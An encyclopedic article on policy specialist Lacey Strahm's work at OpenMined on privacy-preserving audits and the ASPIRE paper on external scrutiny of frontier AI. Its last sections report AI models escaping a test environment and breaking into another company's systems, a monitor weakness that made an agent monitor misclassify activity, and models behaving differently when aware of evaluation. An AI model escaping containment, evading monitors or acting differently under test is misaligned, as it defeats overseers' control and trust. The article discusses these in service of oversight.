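# Lacey Strahm: career at OpenMined and work on privacy-preserving access to AI systems

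## From open government data to privacy law, 2021 to 2022

Lacey Strahm is an American technology policy specialist who has been policy lead at OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data and AI models without copying or seeing them. In 2023 she co-wrote the ASPIRE paper, which sets out requirements for external scrutiny of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. External scrutiny is the examination of an AI system by people its developer does not employ, through audits, evaluations, research or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Strahm previously worked on federal data policy and privacy legislation, and much of her work on external scrutiny concerns how outsiders can get the evidence they need when its owner has reasons to withhold it.

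### The access problem

A video platform might announce that its recommendation system does not lead viewers towards extremist material. The evidence is its own record of which videos it recommended to whom. Giving researchers a copy exposes users' viewing habits, may show competitors how the system works, and creates a second store of sensitive data that thieves could target. If the platform refuses, outsiders cannot tell whether the announcement is true, and a dishonest company can give the same reasons for refusing as an honest one. Sharing an AI model raises a similar problem, since anyone with a copy can run it, alter it or pass it on.

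OpenMined sent the European Commission its *Feedback on the draft Delegated Regulation on data access* when the Commission was drafting rules on researchers' access to data from very large online platforms. In it, OpenMined objected to the assumption in much of the debate about access that researchers must read the data directly or receive a copy. Its objection rests on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let people compute on data or models while limiting what anyone learns about them.

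OpenMined's speciality among these is remote data science, which means analysing data on someone else's server by sending code to it and receiving only approved results. A researcher writes a program using a description of the data, or invented rows with the same columns. The owner inspects the program and runs it on the real records. The researcher receives a result, such as a count or an average, while the records stay on the server. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO*, a post about researchers' rights under the European Union's Digital Services Act, lists safeguards that software can apply, including access controls, a log of every query, a minimum number of people behind any figure and a check on whatever leaves the server.

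Several safeguards are needed even when researchers receive only averages, because averages can reveal information about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks for the mean salary of 100 employees and gets $50,000, then asks for the mean of the same group without one particular person and gets $49,800. The first total is $5,000,000 and the second is $4,930,200, so the missing person earns $69,800. A minimum group size does not prevent this, because both groups are large. A log of queries lets the data owner notice the pair. Another defence, differential privacy, adds random error to each answer. If each mean could be off by as much as $100, the researcher would still know average pay to within 0.2 percent, but her figure for the one employee could be wrong by up to $19,900.

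The approach has worked on real systems. According to OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, LinkedIn let outside researchers send remote queries to about 70 million rows of data related to its recommendation algorithm. A remaining weakness is that the owner chooses which records the code runs on and approves the output, so a researcher who never sees the data needs another reason to believe it is complete and genuine.

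Andrew Trask, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, started OpenMined in 2017. GovAI's *Andrew Trask* also lists him as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and most of Strahm's co-authors on the ASPIRE paper came from that centre. OpenMined's main product is PySyft, an open-source library for remote data science. In 2021 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave $648,000 to support OpenMined. The foundation's *Open Collective Foundation* (2021) describes it as an online community of nearly 12,000 members from academia, industry and government. OpenMined has since become a registered charity in the United States, and its *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists the US and the UK as its main places of operation.

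OpenMined was also lobbying for its field before the earliest dated evidence that Strahm was there. In a submission to the US government, OpenMined (2022) compared PETs with the early internet, which it said had escaped domination by "walled gardens" such as AOL because policymakers had backed free and open-source foundations. OpenMined is a nonprofit, but it has an interest in what its policy papers recommend because it makes the kind of tool it urges governments and platforms to adopt.

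### Education and first jobs

Strahm earned a bachelor's degree in information science at Columbia University, with a concentration in American studies. TechCongress' *Lacey Strahm*, a biography from her later fellowship, also mentions her article in the *Penn Undergraduate Law Journal* on the constitutionality of algorithmic decision systems. Governments use such systems to score or sort people in areas like bail and welfare benefits, and constitutional disputes over them are often about whether a person can learn the reasons for a decision and contest it. The biography doesn't give the article's title or date, so the mention is evidence of her early interest in the accountability of automated systems but not of any particular position.

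Her next documented job was at the Plaintext Group, a technology policy initiative of Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The Federation of American Scientists lists her as an analyst there. According to TechCongress, her work at Schmidt Futures included an effort to revive the federal government's open data movement and improve its practical use of privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), and she helped lead the Technologist in Government programme, which aimed to bring 10,000 technologists into public service, partly through secondments.

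### The 2021 playbook

Strahm's earliest credited policy paper came out of the open data work. In *Playbook For Opening Federal Government Data*, Strahm and Houed (2021) tried to explain why federal agencies withhold data that they could safely release. Her co-author, Victoria Houed, was an associate at the Plaintext Group who had been a software engineer and then a technology fellow in the office of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. The Day One Project, which publishes policy proposals for incoming administrations, released the paper in September 2021.

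The two authors use "open government data" in its statutory sense, to mean public data that an agency holds in machine-readable, non-proprietary formats and lists in a comprehensive inventory. A 2018 law, the OPEN Government Data Act, required agencies to compile such inventories, and every agency had a chief data officer. A federal action plan called for agencies to post their data governance materials by 31 January 2020, but more than half did not. Those that did still had 2,258 non-public datasets at the end of that year.

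Strahm and Houed conclude from this last figure that agencies were withholding a sizable amount of data that they could lawfully share with trusted researchers. The figure alone does not prove this, since some of the 2,258 datasets may be non-public for good legal reasons, and Strahm and Houed rely on a federal commission that had made the same claim. In their opening example, they write that the Covid-19 death toll would have been higher without the health department's steady release of infection data, which is plausible, but they do not estimate how much higher.

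The account of what goes wrong inside agencies is better supported, because it draws on conversations the Plaintext Group held with employees of at least 18 federal bodies, including the FBI, the IRS and NASA, who all spoke in a personal capacity. The authors do not give the number of people or describe how they chose them, so readers cannot tell how common each complaint was. They also warn that the nine obstacles they list overlap, are not exhaustive and are not ranked by importance.

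| Obstacle | Request to Congress | Request to the executive branch |
|---|---|---|
| Budget: no dedicated funds for chief data officers | Fund open data in annual appropriations | Give open data projects priority in the Technology Modernization Fund |
| Workforce: too few full-time staff, too little expertise and training | Direct the creation of a data science job series | Create the series; hire data engineers for temporary "tours of duty" |
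| Guidance: instructions on inventories, due in July 2019, still missing | Press the budget office to release them | Release them; appoint an official to coordinate information policy |
| Incentives: many mandates, little reason to comply | None | Create incentives for agencies that share |
| Community: agencies do not know who else could use their data | None | Plan an open knowledge network; hold an annual hackathon |
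| Quality: some records are clean databases, others photographs of handwritten notes | None | Issue common practices for AI-ready data |
| Privacy: personal data, and little skill in protecting it | Establish a National Secure Data Service | Send privacy researchers to agencies on rotation |
| Security: old systems make release look too risky | None | Issue security guidance; send cybersecurity specialists on rotation |
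| Specificity: requests seldom identify a dataset and a use | None | Run a prize competition and a public register of questions and datasets |

Most of these requests, including the main one, are addressed to the executive branch. Strahm and Houed wanted President Biden to make open data a Cross-Agency Priority Goal, one of the formal objectives in a president's management agenda, and to have a deputy chief technology officer work only on open data. This official would hold a joint appointment at the Office of Management and Budget and the White House science office. The budget office has legal authority over most open data policy but deals mainly with other parts of government, while the science office lacks that authority but can more easily bring in outside technologists. The proposal is sensible given how power is divided in Washington, but it assumes that the main problem is a lack of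 priority and coordination. Strahm and Houed's own evidence of missing money and staff suggests that a new official would soon have needed help from Congress.

The paper's footnotes credit seven of its recommendations to earlier bodies. Four come from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, so its agreement with a Schmidt Futures paper is not independent support. The authors' own contribution was mainly gathering officials' complaints, pairing them with available remedies and saying who should act on each.

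The playbook's discussion of privacy, the part most relevant to Strahm's later career, is short. Much federal data contains personal information, and a dataset that is harmless alone can identify people when combined with another. The playbook therefore calls privacy-enhancing techniques (PETs) necessary and reports that many agencies lack the expertise or guidance to apply them, but it does not explain or compare the techniques. It asks Congress for a National Secure Data Service, the subject of a May 2021 bill (H.R. 3133). The service would help researchers use government data as evidence for policy, set an example in linking records securely, and push agencies towards newer PETs. The playbook suggests that, in the meantime, privacy researchers with National Science Foundation grants could work temporarily inside agencies, alongside the people who look after the data.

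The playbook mostly treats privacy as an obstacle to releasing data. Release is an awkward goal for records about identifiable people, because an agency cannot take back a file it has published. The secure data service points to a different arrangement, in which approved researchers learn from records that the public never receives. OpenMined was building software for much the same purpose, for private companies as well as governments.

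### The TechCongress fellowship

In 2022 Strahm went to work in Congress through TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2015. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* lists her in the June 2022 cohort, with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, working on broadband access, cybersecurity, data privacy, the future of transportation and blockchain. She served under Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington State, then the committee's senior Republican. Her fellowship biography describes her interest in using new technology to promote "democratic ideals like privacy rather than authoritarian outcomes".

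Data privacy is the publicly documented part of this work. In 2022 the United States had no general privacy law, only separate laws for areas such as medical records, credit reports and children's data. The committee had jurisdiction over much of any national law that would replace them. Such a law would set rules for what data companies may collect and how they may use it, whereas PETs limit what an analyst can learn from data a company already lawfully holds. Strahm had addressed the technical side in the playbook, and she gained experience of the legal side at the committee.

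Her exact part in the committee's work is hard to establish, because fellows write memos and letters, do research and help to staff hearings, but rarely sign any of it. In January 2026, TechCongress brought her back by video to teach a new class of fellows about the national data privacy effort she had supported, and presented it as an example of the fellowship at its best (TechCongress, 2026). TechCongress runs the fellowship, so its praise is not independent. Its account does not name a bill, and no public source connects her with a particular one.

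Public sources do not show when Strahm joined OpenMined. OpenMined's *Lacey Strahm* page lists 26 articles under her name, and one of the oldest announces a partnership with Microsoft for the Christchurch Call. The Call is an international effort against violent extremist content online that followed the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to OpenMined, Microsoft had pledged $500,000 for research that uses privacy-enhancing technologies to study the social effects of recommendation systems. Microsoft announced its part in the project in September 2022 in *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online*, three months after TechCongress placed Strahm's cohort. The OpenMined post is undated and could have gone up well after that announcement, so it does not show that she worked there in 2022. Her dated public work on OpenMined's subjects starts in 2023.

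## Joining OpenMined and the case for remote AI audits, 2023

Strahm was writing for OpenMined by June 2023. She and 37 others are credited with OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a long tutorial on examining a company's AI system without seeing its data. The tutorial is undated, but Georgetown University researchers Beers and Toner (2025) date it to June 2023 in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Andrew Trask is listed first and the others alphabetically by first name, so the list doesn't show which parts Strahm wrote.

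### Objections to existing kinds of access

The tutorial argues for outside auditors because they can check what a company claims about its system and ask questions that the company overlooked or preferred not to ask. It then describes three ways to give auditors access.

A company can release the model and its data, or share them under a confidentiality agreement. The authors rule this out for most commercial systems because a company can hardly enforce such an agreement once someone else has a copy. *OpenMined*, a case study of PySyft published on the UK government's website, adds that running a copy may take a lot of computing power and that the copy may come to differ from the version the public is using.

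On-site access brings the researcher to the data. The paper's example is the US government's network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. A researcher with special sworn status enters the building without electronics, analyses the data on a secure computer, gives the code to a staff member and leaves without the results. If the project passes review, the staff member runs the code and sends the output. Few people can work this way, and only from certain places.

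The third option is structured access, in which the company builds an interface (an API) that answers certain questions. This is cheap when many researchers have similar questions. But an unforeseen question needs new engineering, and the UK case study points out that a company could cite the expense as a reason to refuse.

OpenMined's alternative is an interface that auditors extend by submitting their own code. As in the research data centres, the data's owner decides whether to run an outsider's program. PySyft auditors do not have to travel, but they see only mock data, made up of invented rows, so they may miss oddities that a researcher working with the real records in a data centre might notice.

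### The workflow and the GPT-2 example

The workflow is remote data science with a few additions. The company loads a real and a mock version of whatever it will open to audit, and the auditor registers on the company's server. The auditor then submits a program with a description of the project. The company can test the code on the mock data and ask for changes before it approves a run on the real data.

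In the tutorial, the real data is a log of prompts and responses from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenMined produced the log, and the file's name suggests that it has 100 rows. A fictional auditor, Alice Jay, wants to know whether the responses are toxic. She loads an existing hate speech classifier, which scores each piece of text, and runs it on the mock responses to check that her code works with the log's format. The scores from this test are meaningless. She then submits the code, restricted to a single use on the real log. Her project description also mentions bias, but the audit covers only toxicity because the code for measuring how the responses portray demographic groups is disabled.

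The company's administrator reads Alice's code, runs it on the real log, looks at the scores and puts them on the server for her. Alice can then count how many responses the classifier rates as toxic without reading any of them, but she cannot easily tell whether the classifier is right. For example, she could not tell from a high score alone that a response had quoted an insult in order to condemn it. She could ask the company to release a few high-scoring responses, but that would require another approval and disclose some of the text the method is meant to protect.

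The authors chose a log because they think it is better evidence than test prompts. A log records how people used the system, while an auditor who types in prompts is guessing how they will use it. The argument is good for common uses but weaker for rare and dangerous ones, which may not have happened yet, and a model that nobody has used has no log.

The tutorial example leaves a lot of power with the company, which computes the answer to the auditor's question and sees it before releasing it. A company that disliked the scores could withhold them or deposit different ones. The authors describe an ideal in which only the auditor learns the answer. They also acknowledge that auditors will need a way to know that results are not fake, but they leave the subject to later posts.

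The other weakness is that the auditor has to trust the log in this version of the system, as the authors state. Suppose 10 of the 100 responses were toxic and the company deleted eight of them before the audit. Alice would find two toxic responses in 92, or about 2 percent instead of 10, even though her code ran exactly as she wrote it.

OpenMined proposed five setups for different budgets, levels of trust and kinds of audit question. The GPT-2 example uses Setup 1, the simplest and cheapest, which handles fixed datasets such as a user log or training data. Setups 2 and 3 allow more kinds of question about a model. Verification starts with Setup 3 and increases up to Setup 5, which the authors say would make it very difficult for a company to fake, swap or tamper with what the auditor is examining.

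They mention signed hashes among the tools for later posts. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If a company filed a hash of its log with an outside registry every day, an auditor could detect later deletions, but not entries the company left out before calculating the hash. Verification therefore eventually has to cover the system that writes the log. Beers and Toner still described protection against deleted logs and swapped models as something future setups could include.

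### The Dailymotion pilot

OpenMined tried Setup 1 on real company data in 2023, through the Christchurch Call's Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. When the initiative began in September 2022, New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ (2022) reported that New Zealand and Microsoft were funding it and that the software should let researchers compare algorithms across several companies. According to the UK case study, four outside researchers sent queries to LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion during the first phase, which ended on 11 November 2023.

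Dailymotion supplied data on 10 million video recommendations, according to *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a paper on infrastructure for this kind of analysis. Beers and Toner explain that the dataset linked each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers proposed to use a suggestiveness score to study whether sexually or otherwise suggestive videos got extra promotion. They sent Dailymotion their code and an explanation of the analysis, and the company allowed the code to run. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

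They also measured how unevenly the platforms spread their recommendations. On one Dailymotion algorithm, the top 10 percent of videos received 75 percent of all recommendations, and the Gini coefficient was 0.68. This coefficient is 0 when every item is recommended equally often and approaches 1 when a single item gets all the recommendations. LinkedIn's two algorithms scored 0.31 and 0.28. The difference does not show that Dailymotion's algorithm is less fair, because people use a video site and a professional network differently. OpenDP also notes that each row of the LinkedIn data recorded only the top post in a user's feed.

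Accounts of the privacy protection differ slightly. The UK case study describes differential privacy as a guarantee for queries on both platforms. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* reports that LinkedIn required differential privacy, while Dailymotion relied on access controls and approved each query by hand. The paper also describes the Gini calculation as differentially private, so the researchers may have used it at Dailymotion even though the company did not require it.

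The pilot's clearest practical benefit was that it reduced legal work. Beers and Toner write that the project did not need an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. A small research team might otherwise spend months negotiating before it can ask any questions.

The published Dailymotion finding is little help in assessing the promotion of extremist content, the Christchurch Call's concern, because an algorithm could treat suggestive videos neutrally while still promoting extremist ones. The data also covered what the platform recommended, but not what happened to viewers afterwards. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* lists real-world effects and the spread of content between platforms among the subjects that the pilot's technical report left for further study.

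The pilot also could not show what happens when a company does not want an audit. Both platforms had agreed to take part, and Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's deployments so far, owners could refuse any question. They conclude that legislation may have to compel access for important research. The UK case study makes a much stronger claim, that the pilot proves privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. Two willing companies are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as the same page warns that PySyft was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

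Most of these accounts come from people close to the project. Jack Bandy and Dave Buckley are two of the technical report's four authors. Bandy had also signed the audit tutorial, and OpenMined lists Buckley alongside Strahm on its policy team. Helen Toner had given feedback on the tutorial. Strahm did not co-write the technical report, and her documented contribution in 2023 is mainly in policy.

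### Policy submissions

Three government consultations on access to AI systems and platform data opened in the spring of 2023, and OpenMined credits Strahm with a piece on each. The evidence that she wrote them is stronger for the two American pieces, because OpenMined's summaries name her in the text as the policy lead who set out the proposals. The European piece has only her byline, which is weaker evidence because OpenMined's posts are undated and an organisation can reassign old posts to current staff. However, the order of posts on OpenMined's policy page fits the dates of the consultations.

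The European piece is *OpenMined's Take on DSA Article 40 Data Access Regulation*. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large platforms. From 25 April to 31 May 2023, the European Commission collected evidence on how this access should work. It received 133 contributions, many about application procedures and who would qualify as a vetted researcher.

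OpenMined stated its position on Article 40 most clearly in its later feedback on the Commission's draft rules, which *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* (Vermeulen, 2024) dates to 29 October 2024. OpenMined asked the Commission to make its planned data access portal a thin layer that coordinates queries to the platforms' own servers. Otherwise, it argued, the portal would need as much storage as all the large platforms combined. This looks exaggerated, since a research project seldom needs everything a platform holds. Its narrower argument against copying data is stronger, because once researchers have raw data, neither the platform nor a regulator can reliably find out where it goes. The Commission has since adopted its rules, but *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) still found significant legal, technical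 and organisational barriers to research.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for comments on national AI priorities on 23 May 2023, according to Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023). Strahm's response dealt with the effects of AI on people's lives. According to OpenMined's *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities*, she proposed remote audits that could also draw on data from third parties. For example, a film service has records of what it recommended late at night, but not of whether the viewer then slept badly. A sleep-tracking company may have those sleep records, but has good reasons not to give them to a film company. Under Strahm's proposal, an auditor would write code using mock versions of both datasets and receive only the answer once the code was approved to run on the real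 data.

Someone still has to bring the two datasets together. The audit tutorial expresses doubt that organisations can often find an intermediary that all of them trust and that understands each one's data. It suggests using a secure enclave, which is hardware that protects data during processing and can prove which software it is running. Each data owner would keep a veto.

Strahm's response compares AI audits to drug development, in which laboratory tests come before trials on people and monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale. The comparison helps explain when to audit but makes auditing look easier than it is. Drug trials usually assign treatments at random, whereas matching film recommendations with sleep records could show that heavy viewers sleep less only because poor sleepers watch more films. To find out whether watching films reduces sleep, an auditor would need an experiment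 or a careful statistical design as well as access. The film example and the drug comparison also appear in the 38-author tutorial, so Strahm was presenting OpenMined's shared arguments to government.

The third response went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA (2023) asked which policies would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe, and set a deadline of 12 June. The central claim of OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability* is that auditors want "access to answers, not data". Someone investigating bias needs to know whether a system is biased, but doesn't need billions of individual records. Strahm's response therefore recommends structured transparency, OpenMined's term for arrangements that let people learn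 the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. It urges policymakers to consider PETs when they write rules on outside access, because it considers the technology mature enough for this use.

The argument is strongest when auditors know what they are looking for. Investigators often find problems by noticing something unexpected as they read through records, which is harder when a system releases only answers to approved questions.

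NTIA took up part of the proposal. Its March 2024 report described lack of access as one of the chief barriers to accountability that commenters had identified. The report's chapter on access, *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), cites OpenMined twice, once among those urging the government to facilitate outside access and once to support the statement that PETs can reduce privacy risks. Others, including GovAI and researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago, had made similar points, so the citations do not show that OpenMined changed NTIA's position.

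NTIA did not adopt the principle of answers instead of data. It accepted that inputs and outputs might be enough for a study of discrimination, but said rigorous inquiries could require access to parts of the model itself. It also quoted a commenter who wanted auditors to have resources to simulate the access someone would have after stealing the model.

OpenMined later wrote that its comments had "directly informed" the report, and that NTIA had cited OpenMined's advocacy of structured transparency as a way to "balance access with security". NTIA attributes the latter phrase to GovAI in the report's access chapter.

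## The ASPIRE paper on external scrutiny, November 2023

Strahm's submissions to government argued for one particular way of giving outsiders access to AI systems. In late 2023 she co-authored a paper on the broader question of what else outsiders need to scrutinize these systems effectively. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) lists six requirements, abbreviated as ASPIRE: Access, Searching attitude, Proportionality to the risks, Independence, Resources and Expertise. LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The authors presented the paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

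Strahm is the ninth of ten authors and the only one from OpenMined. Eight of the others list GovAI as an affiliation, and the tenth author, Rumman Chowdhury, lists Humane Intelligence and a Harvard research centre. OpenMined had already been in touch with three of her co-authors, Emma Bluemke, Joe O'Brien and Chowdhury, whom it thanked in its June 2023 audit tutorial. The ASPIRE paper does not specify who wrote which parts. Its passages on PETs and structured access fit Strahm's work, but her co-author Benjamin Bucknall had also written a report on structured access that year, so they are not evidence that she wrote them. OpenMined's summary of the paper, *Building a Framework for External Scrutiny of Frontier AI Models*, introduces Strahm as the organisation's policy lead and does not mention PETs.

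### Governance as an information problem

The ASPIRE paper treats AI governance as partly a problem of information. People choosing a product, campaigners pressing for a law and officials writing one all need to know what a model can do, whether it reliably does what its users and developers intend, and how it affects the world. Most of this information comes from the developer, which might misrepresent what it knows. Tobacco companies had data showing that their products were harmful and concealed it for about fifty years.

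Even an honest developer is unlikely to find every important flaw in a language model, because the model can behave in so many ways. The developer may also have reasons not to look very hard. Outsiders can therefore help by checking a company's claims and finding what it missed, much as OpenMined's tutorial had argued.

When the paper appeared, 15 AI companies had signed White House commitments that called for outside red-teaming, and the UK had put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues worried more about the quality of outside testing than about whether it would happen. Poor scrutiny can do harm by making people feel safe. Their example is Enron, the American energy company whose outside auditors failed to uncover and report its continuing fraud. The authors blame the auditors' lack of independence from management, their incentives not to criticise it, formulaic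 auditing standards, and an oversight committee short of expertise and resources.

### The six requirements

**Access** covers the model itself and information about how the company developed and uses it. Wider access makes the model more likely to leak, which nobody can undo, and even details of its size and training methods can help someone build a similar one. The ASPIRE paper suggests structured access as one way to balance the need for scrutiny against these risks.

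The ASPIRE paper calls for a **searching attitude** instead of reliance on checklists. Results from benchmarks, or standard tests, are easy to compare and often informative, but the tests become obsolete quickly and a developer can design for them. Volkswagen, for example, built cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. The paper argues that scrutinisers should work more like scientists than auditors. They should try to "break" a model by provoking bad behaviour and "stretch" it to find the upper limit of its abilities, with legal protection if they act in good faith. The Volkswagen comparison is still relevant. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a model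 may behave differently under test without anyone having intended it.

**Proportionality** means more scrutiny for riskier systems. The ASPIRE paper proposes judging risk by a model's capabilities, the novelty of its design, its potential for accidents and misuse, where people will use it and how many it will affect. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before testing it, so the paper suggests starting from predictions based on earlier models and adjusting the scrutiny as results come in.

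**Independence** requires the developer to give up some control over who the scrutinisers are and how they are paid, which questions and methods they use, what access they get, and what happens to the results. OpenMined's summary puts this more strongly than the paper does, calling for evaluators who are "truly independent" on most of these points.

**Resources** means time, money and computing power. The ASPIRE paper attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to a certification process rushed by Boeing's competition with a rival. In its account of proportionality, the paper also notes that changes to an existing aircraft face less scrutiny than a new design. The example fits awkwardly with that account because the 737 MAX was a modified version of an existing aircraft. An AI company could likewise present a much more capable model as an update, so regulators would need to judge a model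 by what it can do rather than what its developer calls it.

**Expertise** has to come from many people, because no single team knows enough about a general-purpose system. Some of it is scarce. For example, only a few government bodies may be able to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The requirements can conflict. The ASPIRE paper calls for developers to provide enough money and computing power for scrutiny, but it also warns that a developer who controls scrutinisers' pay can push them towards friendly treatment. A common fund that all developers paid into could separate the money from the choice of scrutiniser. The paper recommends standards of independence that take account of pay, but does not design such a fund.

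### Timing and recommendations

Anderljung and colleagues want outside scrutiny at three stages. During development, outsiders could study smaller models or training data to predict what a larger model will do, test the larger model as it trains, and check whether the developer is keeping its public safety commitments. Before deployment, they could imitate malicious users and test the safeguards. After deployment, they would look for changes in the system and for its effects on society, since users often discover abilities that nobody found earlier. The outsiders' findings might lead the developer to restrict or even withdraw a model.

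The ASPIRE paper says little about a company's own use of a model before release. It considers the risk that someone steals an unreleased model, but not the risk that the model causes damage while its developer is using it. By 2026 the latter risk had become one of the main reasons for sending outsiders into AI companies.

Their recommendations to policymakers start with a legal requirement to give qualified scrutinisers sufficient and secure access, with some form of vetting to decide who qualifies. They also propose:

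- legal protection for good-faith testing, and limits on confidentiality agreements
- competing teams of testers, ideally with rewards for exposing flaws
- standards that define what to look for without prescribing the method
- a scale of scrutiny similar to the biosafety levels used for laboratories
- public funding to train evaluators outside the companies

Most specifically, the paper recommends that current frontier models undergo at least six months of outside scrutiny or red-teaming before deployment, and longer as the risks increase. It mentions that GPT-4 received six months of evaluation before release and that new drugs and aircraft can receive several years, but it does not derive the six-month figure from how long particular tests take. The GPT-4 precedent shows that a company could delay a release that long in 2023, but not that six months is enough to find the important problems.

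### Kinds of access and the place of PETs

An appendix lists the kinds of access that scrutinisers need.

| Kind of access | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Automated sampling of outputs, with their probabilities | Run many tests and calculate standard measures of performance |
| Fine-tuning, or further training | Discover the full range of a model's abilities and behaviour |
| Base model, without safety measures | See what the model could do if users disabled its safeguards |
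| Model families and earlier versions | Predict the abilities of future models |
| Model internals | Understand why the model behaves as it does |
| Training data, or good information about it | Predict dangerous abilities and failures |
| Every component of the deployed system | See how the model behaves together with other software |
| Data from third parties | Measure the system's effects on the world |
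| Background information about the model | Learn about its algorithm, computing power and internal test results |

In its discussion of third-party data, the ASPIRE paper cites OpenMined's audit tutorial for the idea of a privacy-preserving agreement to share such data. To study AI-generated disinformation, for example, scrutinisers would need data from social media companies as well as from the AI developer. Strahm had made a similar proposal to the White House with her example of film recommendations and sleep records. The paper also recommends that policymakers support the development of PETs and tools for structured access.

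OpenMined's approach could also help with training data. The ASPIRE paper acknowledges that scrutinisers may not need the data itself if they can learn enough about its sources, cleaning and composition, which is close to Strahm's argument for access to answers. The simplest PySyft setup handles only fixed datasets, so it is poorly suited to much of the list. Fine-tuning a model or examining its internals requires running the model, often many times, with each test depending on the last.

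### Who can refuse a question

The framework's account of independence poses a problem for OpenMined. Anderljung and colleagues write that whoever controls access has "de-facto veto power" over any scrutiny. Under the framework, a developer should give up some control in four areas. In the basic PySyft workflow, the owner keeps control of three of them: access, the questions and the results.

Requiring approval also means that a company could prevent a thorough investigation through delay, without refusing anything. Suppose an auditor needs 20 rounds of questions, each depending on earlier answers, and the company takes three working days to approve each program. Waiting for approval alone would take 60 working days, or 12 weeks, nearly half of the six months that the authors recommend.

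Removing the approval step would not work, because someone has to stop programs that would copy out the private records. Beers and Toner suggest legislation to compel access, which is a good answer to outright refusal and is consistent with the ASPIRE paper's own call for mandatory access. The law would have to distinguish a program that exposes private data from one written to answer a question the owner doesn't welcome, set a time limit for approval, and name someone other than the owner to settle disputes. It would also need a way to check that the owner ran the program on the right data, a problem OpenMined later worked on in trials with secure enclaves.

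PETs therefore contribute more to access than to independence. They weaken a company's excuse that it cannot admit outsiders without exposing its users or its secrets, but the company can still refuse without a good reason.

The ASPIRE paper also acknowledges that external scrutiny will probably miss some important risks and that people may trust it too much. Scrutiny will make a difference only if it changes decisions, which may require regulators and the public to have more power over developers. The paper favors recommendations that seemed beneficial in many situations, which makes them less concrete. As a result, ASPIRE is useful for finding weaknesses in an audit, but it sets no threshold for when an audit is independent enough and gives no rule for choosing between conflicting requirements.

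### Embedded assessments in 2026

Outside evaluators gained much deeper access to AI companies in 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the incident to argue that testing models through an interface before release is not enough. They want outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with access to internal systems, staff and documents.

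Markus Anderljung, the first author of the ASPIRE paper, also co-wrote this newer one, which would give evaluators more access and time. Evaluators would get the same access as employees doing similar work. The developer would have to grant their requests unless it had a specific reason not to, and explain any refusal to them. Assessments would run continuously instead of for a fixed period before release, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

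In an early pilot of such access in March 2026, one staff member of METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI company Anthropic used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made the system much less likely to monitor it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote auditor working from mock data would probably not have known to ask about it.

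Charnock and colleagues also argue that on-site work can be more secure than remote work, because remote evaluators often need login details that an attacker could steal. OpenMined's tutorial had objected to on-site access because few people can use it. Both arguments have some merit. The security argument applies less when auditors submit code for approval than when they use a model directly from a remote location, because they never have free use of the model. But the approval requirement also limits what they can explore.

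#### OpenAI's pilots

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. The terms give them far more access than the public gets, but less than Altman promised.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, also with limited access.

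Critics focused on what the evaluators could learn from staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the voluntary effort but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

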